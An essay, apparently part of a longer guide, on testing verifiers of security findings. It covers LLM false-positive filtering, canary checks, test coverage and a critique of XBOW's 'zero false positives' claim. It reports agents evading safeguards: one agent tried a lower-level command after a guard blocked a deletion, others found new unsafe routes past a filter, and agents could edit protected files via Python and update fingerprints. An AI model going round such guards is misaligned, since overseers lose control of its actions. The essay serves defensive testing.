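GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same false-report rate, but DeepSeek V4 Pro discarded more than a fifth of its true findings, while GPT-5.6 Sol discarded fewer than one in 50. DeepSeek V4 Flash discarded about as many true findings as V4 Pro and still had a high false-report rate. A buyer who saw only the false-report rates would rank GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro as roughly equal. The models also proposed different findings and ran in different tools, so the table does not isolate how well each model reviews findings.

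The models' findings varied between runs. GLM-5.3 found 127 confirmed vulnerabilities in one run and 115 in the other, but only 82 appeared in both. Across all 24 models in the wider study, an average run found between 68% and 91% of the vulnerabilities that the same model found in two runs combined. A tester who wants to measure only the verifier should therefore save one set of findings and give it to every version of the verifier. Otherwise, a change in the findings could be mistaken for a change in the verifier.

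The other study added a language model to a conventional scanner. In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) built 200 test cases on two deliberately insecure web applications and scanned them with Burp Suite, a widely used commercial tool. Burp reported 91 vulnerabilities, 70 real and 21 false. A program then resent each web request and gave the new reply to GLM-4, which judged whether the vulnerability was real.

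With the researchers' main prompt, GLM-4 raised the share of findings that were true from 77% to 83%. It removed 10 of the 21 false findings, but also 16 of the 70 real vulnerabilities.

| Type of vulnerability | False findings removed | True findings kept |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 10 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Cross-site scripting | 0 of 4 | 13 of 16 |
| Command injection | 0 of 4 | 18 of 18 |
| File inclusion | 0 of 1 | 18 of 18 |

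GLM-4 rejected 83% of the false SQL injection reports but also 72% of the true ones, so it seems to have rejected most reports of that type with little regard to whether they were right. It removed no false findings of the other three types. The overall figure, 10 of 21 false findings removed, shows neither problem.

The sample is also too small for firm conclusions. Sun and colleagues give a 95% interval of 19% to 76% for the share of false findings removed. A standard exact calculation gives about 26% to 70%, which is still consistent with either a poor filter or a fairly good one. Sun and colleagues estimate that they would need about 200 false findings to have a good chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point improvement. Their main prompt kept six more true findings than a simpler one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

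The result also depends on what the tester counts as one finding. Burp groups related requests into alerts, and the 91 reports formed about 30 alerts. When a model had to accept or reject a whole alert, it removed at most nine false findings, and in doing so kept only 45 of the 70 true ones. Judging each request separately with the simpler prompt removed ten and kept 48. The tester should therefore state whether a "case" is one request, one alert or one underlying flaw.

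Sun and colleagues repeated the test with ZAP, a free scanner, on the same two applications. The model removed eight of ZAP's 27 false findings and kept 48 of its 55 true ones. The seven true findings it removed were all command injections whose replies contained no visible output from the command. It had kept every true command injection among Burp's findings.

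## What a passed suite proves and what it does not

Suppose a verifier rejects all eight false findings in the file-read suite and accepts both controls. Its developer may want to tell customers that no false finding will get through. That conclusion needs four premises:

- The label on every test case is correct.
- The verifier that passed the test is the one customers use.
- The suite covers every way in which a false finding could pass.
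- Attackers will not change their methods in response to the verifier.

In practice, a tester can cover only the ways past the verifier that somebody has thought of, so the argument needs both the premise about coverage and the last premise. If the suite covered every way, attackers would have nothing new to try, and the last premise would be unnecessary.

### Labels and versions

A wrong label can cause a test suite to count a verifier's mistake as a correct answer. If the tester labels a real vulnerability as false, the suite counts the verifier's rejection of it as correct. The same happens when the tester mistakenly uses a false finding as a control, labeled as real, and the verifier accepts it.

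A tester who labelled every closed bug bounty report as false would mislabel some real flaws, because companies close reports for many reasons. Under GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, the software company's instructions for handling bounty reports, staff can close a report as "Informative" if it describes a feature. They may also reject a report as out of scope but still open a task to deal with the problem.

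The reason for closing a report may also not show whether its claim was true. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why bounty reports fail, mentions one titled "HTTP PUT method enabled". PUT is a type of web request that can place a file on a server. The reviewers closed the report as spam because it reused an already published demonstration. If the demonstration came from another server, the report was a false finding, but the closure does not show whether the reported server accepted PUT requests.

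The verifier can also change after the test. XBOW advertises that it sends each task to the model that currently does it best and switches when a better one appears. After a switch, the test result for any check that relies on a model may be out of date.

Customers can weaken a verifier without changing its software. A customer might reuse last year's canary or leave it in a public log, and the verifier could then accept a finding that it rejected in the test.

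### The cases nobody tried

*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) makes the classic argument about coverage. Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There were 2^54 possible pairs, or about 18 quadrillion. One multiplication took tens of microseconds, so testing every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years.

The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones users would need, so it had to get all of them right. A tester who checked only inputs and outputs could try just a tiny sample, and might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never "their absence".

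The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds two qualifications to the remark in its title. If a function has few enough possible inputs, trying them all can prove it correct. A test can also show that a bug is absent for the input tested.

Neither qualification helps the developer much. A finding can contain any text, program or log, so nobody can test every possible finding. The eight results do apply to the eight findings tested, but if the verifier includes a language model, even the same finding may get a different verdict next time.

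The file-read suite has gaps that an attacker could use. Suppose the verifier explains each rejection by showing the canary it expected. The finder could copy that string, search the manuals application for it and submit the search request as new evidence. When the verifier repeated the request, the results page would display the canary as the search term, and the verifier would accept the finding.

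The suite includes a search for a canary, but it uses the one from the previous run. A verifier can pass that case by creating a new canary for each run. If the finder may resubmit during the same run, though, the verifier can still accept a canary copied from its messages. No case tests what those messages reveal. Planting a new canary before every attempt would stop this attack.

Dijkstra's answer to the multiplier problem was to examine how the mechanism works inside. A tester who read this verifier's code could notice that the rejection message contains the canary, even if they hadn't thought of the attack.

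### Learning from the test

The finder in that example succeeded because it learned from a rejection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 defences that protect language models from hostile prompts. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally shown near-zero attack success. This result is a good reason not to rely on a fixed list of attacks, though it does not predict a verifier's bypass rate.

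An AI agent can find a way around a check without any human attacker. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of agents that use tools to carry out transactions. When a filter blocked 94% of the unsafe actions, the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed, and in most settings they finished fewer than one task in 20 both safely and correctly. This is a single study, and its agents were not submitting security findings, but a finder that keeps trying until a verifier accepts something could behave similarly.

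Developers learn from the test, so a score from rerunning the same cases after fixes is weak evidence. In the extreme, they could store a fingerprint of each of the eight false findings and reject anything that matched. The verifier would then get a perfect score without getting better at detecting other false findings. Honest fixes usually do more than this, but they can still be too narrow.

The repaired tools in Philipp's project stopped every attack in the catalogue, but he describes a remaining way around them. A guard blocked common commands that could change a protected file. An agent might still change the file through a programming language such as Python, then update the stored fingerprint to match.

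One of the project's agents had already tried to get around a guard while doing legitimate work. The guard blocked it from deleting a leftover branch (a separate line of changes to the code). The agent then tried a lower-level command that the guard did not cover, and another permission system stopped it. The score before the fixes is better evidence than the score after them of how a verifier handles attacks its developers have not seen.

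Publishing a suite lets outsiders check the labels and repeat the test, but it also makes this problem worse. Once customers compare products by their scores, developers have a reason to fix the published cases first. Attackers can also see which tricks a verifier probably rejects and spend their time on others.

Published cases may also end up in a language model's training data. When XBOW (2024) released its benchmarks for AI security tools, it asked model developers not to train on them and included a marker, which it calls a canary string, to identify the material. The string is meant to keep the benchmarks out of training data, not to prove that an attack worked. The string helps only if developers look for it and exclude the material.

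A clean result therefore shows only that this version of the verifier resisted these attacks under these conditions. For the file-read suite, the developer could write that version 3.2 rejected all eight false findings and accepted both controls in each of five runs. The developer should add that the tester planted a new canary for every run and that the finder could not resubmit after a rejection.

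### Guarantees that come from the design

Some checks have stronger support than a test record because their design rules out a whole class of attacks. Dolan-Gavitt recommended canaries that contain a UUID, a standard type of long identifier. A randomly generated UUID has 122 random bits, which gives about 5 × 10^36 possible values. An attacker making a billion guesses a second for a century would have less than one chance in 10^18 of finding the right one.

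Testing alone could not show that a single guess has so little chance of success. By the rule of three, that would take more than 10^37 clean cases. Calculating the probability directly covers every possible guess, including ones that no tester would think of.

It does not cover other ways to obtain the string. A canary check may accept a false finding because the finder guessed the canary (with probability *g*), found a leaked copy (*l*), reached it by a route other than the reported flaw (*r*) or read it with the owner's permission (*o*). If the verifier has no other weaknesses, the probability *p* that it accepts the finding is at most the sum of these:

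*p* ≤ *g* + *l* + *r* + *o*.

A random UUID makes *g* practically zero but leaves the other three unchanged. If *l* is 1%, *o* is 0.5% and *r* is zero, the upper limit on *p* is about 1.5%, and doubling the length of the canary would make no noticeable difference. *g* is practically zero only if the software generating the UUID produces truly unpredictable strings.

A proof about the verifier's code can rule out more bypasses than testing guessed attacks can. Philipp's agents proved that whenever their checker accepts a proof, the input contains conditions that no combination of values can satisfy. This result covers every possible input, so it does not depend on anyone having thought of the right attack.

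The project also found errors in three checkers that other people had written. One, lrat-check, accepted a final step with no justification. It therefore confirmed that the conditions "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or x₂" contradict each other, although both hold whenever x₂ is true. Another, drat-trim, read the number -010 as -8 because it treated the leading zero as a sign of base eight, as some programming languages do. As a result, it reported a contradiction where there was none.

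A proof still depends on assumptions, and Dijkstra gave an example from his own work. When he and his colleagues implemented the programming language ALGOL 60, they made the computer treat two numbers as equal if they differed only in the last stored digit. As a result, a = b and b = c no longer guaranteed that a = c. A correctness proof that assumed this guarantee would be wrong on that computer even if its logic was valid. Dijkstra and his colleagues soon reversed the decision.

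Philipp describes a similar gap between a proof and the program people run. As a test, the project swapped the commands that end the checker after an acceptance and after a rejection. The altered program still passed formal verification, but it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The original proof about the checker covered its decision but not the message users see. The project later extended that proof to cover the choice between the two endings, but not the code that prints the message.

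A verifier can accept a correct proof of the wrong claim. Sundance, a solver for checking software, ignored commands to discard some conditions. In one test, the only contradiction involved a condition that it should have discarded. Sundance reported a contradiction and supplied a valid proof, which Philipp's verified checker accepted. The proof was correct for the conditions Sundance used, but they differed from those in the original problem. A verifier of security findings makes the same mistake if it confirms an exploit against version 2.0 of the manuals application when the claim names version 2.1.

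Philipp thinks the main remaining risk is in the specifications, the formal statements of what a program should do. His tools can prevent an agent from changing a specification, but no tool can check that the specification expresses what people meant. One specification in the project failed four of six independent reviews before the team accepted it, even though the project's own validator reported complete success during each review.

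Language models may worsen this problem when they write the specifications. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Specifications for security checks could be easier or harder to translate than those planning tasks.

For the manuals application, a developer might specify that a finding is real if a visitor can read a file outside the manuals folder. If the owner also publishes safety leaflets from a second folder, the verifier would accept a report that visitors can read those leaflets. A mathematical proof that the verifier follows its specification would not help, because the specification is wrong.

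Strong guarantees can still save a lot of testing. If the canary is random, the tester needs only a few cases where the finder guesses it to check that the comparison works. The tester can put the remaining effort into finding leaked canaries, alternative routes and files the owner meant to share.

### The claim of zero false positives

XBOW promised "zero false positives" in the title of its Black Hat talk. In the abstract, Dolan-Gavitt wrote that the company's validators can "conclusively determine" whether an exploit is real. An agent could therefore make any number of attempts without creating more work for human reviewers.

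Even a tiny error rate would matter when a tool makes many attempts. XBOW attacked each application in its study 100 times for each of up to four groups of vulnerabilities, so one application could require 400 runs. If one run in 10,000 ended with an accepted false finding, 1,000 applications at 400 runs each would produce about 40 of them.

The limits Dolan-Gavitt listed in the talk are hard to reconcile with literally zero false positives. He said the heuristic checks for file reading, SQL injection and server-side request forgery, which do not need a planted canary, have "somewhat higher" false-positive rates. He acknowledged that intended behaviour can pass even a canary check, and called canaries only "fairly robust" against cheating. Flaws in business logic and in access to other users' records are inherently hard to validate automatically, so the claim would cover little in those areas.

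Outside confirmation was also incomplete at the time. XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities from the study, 22 of which had CVE numbers, and had about 650 more issues left to report. A finding without a CVE number can still be real, but the claim of zero false findings seems to have rested largely on XBOW's own checks, and the error rate of those checks cannot be measured by using them alone.

The company's bug-bounty work gives a better view of how outsiders judged its findings. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, the company submitted nearly 1,060 reports through HackerOne, with these results:

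| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged, mostly acknowledged but not yet resolved | 303 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

Of the 678 reports that were not duplicates and had received a decision, 245 (36%) were judged informative or not applicable. XBOW's own figures therefore contradict its claim, in the same article, that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue.

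The 36% is not a false-positive rate either. Many of the informative reports went to programmes whose rules excluded the type of vulnerability reported, so the flaws may have been real. XBOW's security staff also reviewed the findings before submission, so the figures reflect their judgement as well as the verifier's results. To learn how many findings were false, someone would have to examine the 245 reports individually.

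XBOW's later wording is less consistent and sometimes more careful. Its webinar announcement *200 Zero-Days, Zero False Positives* (2025) has "zero" in the title but "near-zero" in the description. By November 2026, XBOW's website distinguished generally available vulnerability types, which XBOW confirms with fixed rules, from types labeled as preview. This distinction is more useful to a customer than a single claim about all findings because it shows which findings need closer review.

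Pentest-Tools.com, another security company, also claims zero false positives. In *We brought AI Pentests to DEF CON. Here's what practitioners actually said*, it bases the claim on a private beta, bug-bounty programmes and work for clients. If a company also states how many findings people checked and who checked them, a record like this can justify saying that it has found no false positives so far, but not promising that every future finding will be real.

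### What a passed suite is good for

A passed suite is most useful for catching regressions, which are faults that a change introduces into working software. The cases do not need to cover every attack or be a random sample to do this. If version 3.2 rejected a finding with an administrator's cookie and version 3.3 accepts it, the developer knows the new version has lost a protection. XBOW's developers switched off their test browser's same-origin policy by mistake. A case that depended on that policy could have revealed the problem on the next run.

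A tester can also use the suite to compare two versions or products, as long as at least one of them fails a case. If one verifier fails only the case with a leaked canary and another fails only the case with an altered application, a customer can decide which weakness matters more for their system. If both verifiers pass every case, one may still be better than the other, and the tester needs harder cases to find out, starting with attacks that combine several tricks.

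After the suite passes, the tester can look for gaps in the tests by deliberately introducing faults into the verifier. Philipp's project did this with a program that reads formal problems. Reviewers made 18 small changes to the program, and the original tests missed 15 of them. Three of the missed changes could have led to wrong proofs, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The project added 101 tests, which together caught all 18.

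To check the file-read suite, the tester could remove the network rule that opens only the application's port and rerun every case. The verifier should now accept the finding that reads the canary through another service. If it still rejects that finding, perhaps because the other service is not running, the case never tested the rule, and the earlier pass is not evidence that the verifier stops that attack. The tester can repeat this for each check, then write new cases for any check whose removal does not make a case fail.

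This method cannot reveal a check the verifier never had. To find missing checks, Philipp relied on independent reviewers who tried to construct specific counterexamples. In the fourth review of one specification, they found a specially written name that two parts of the system read differently, which made the system certify a false result. The project fixed the error and kept the example as a permanent test.
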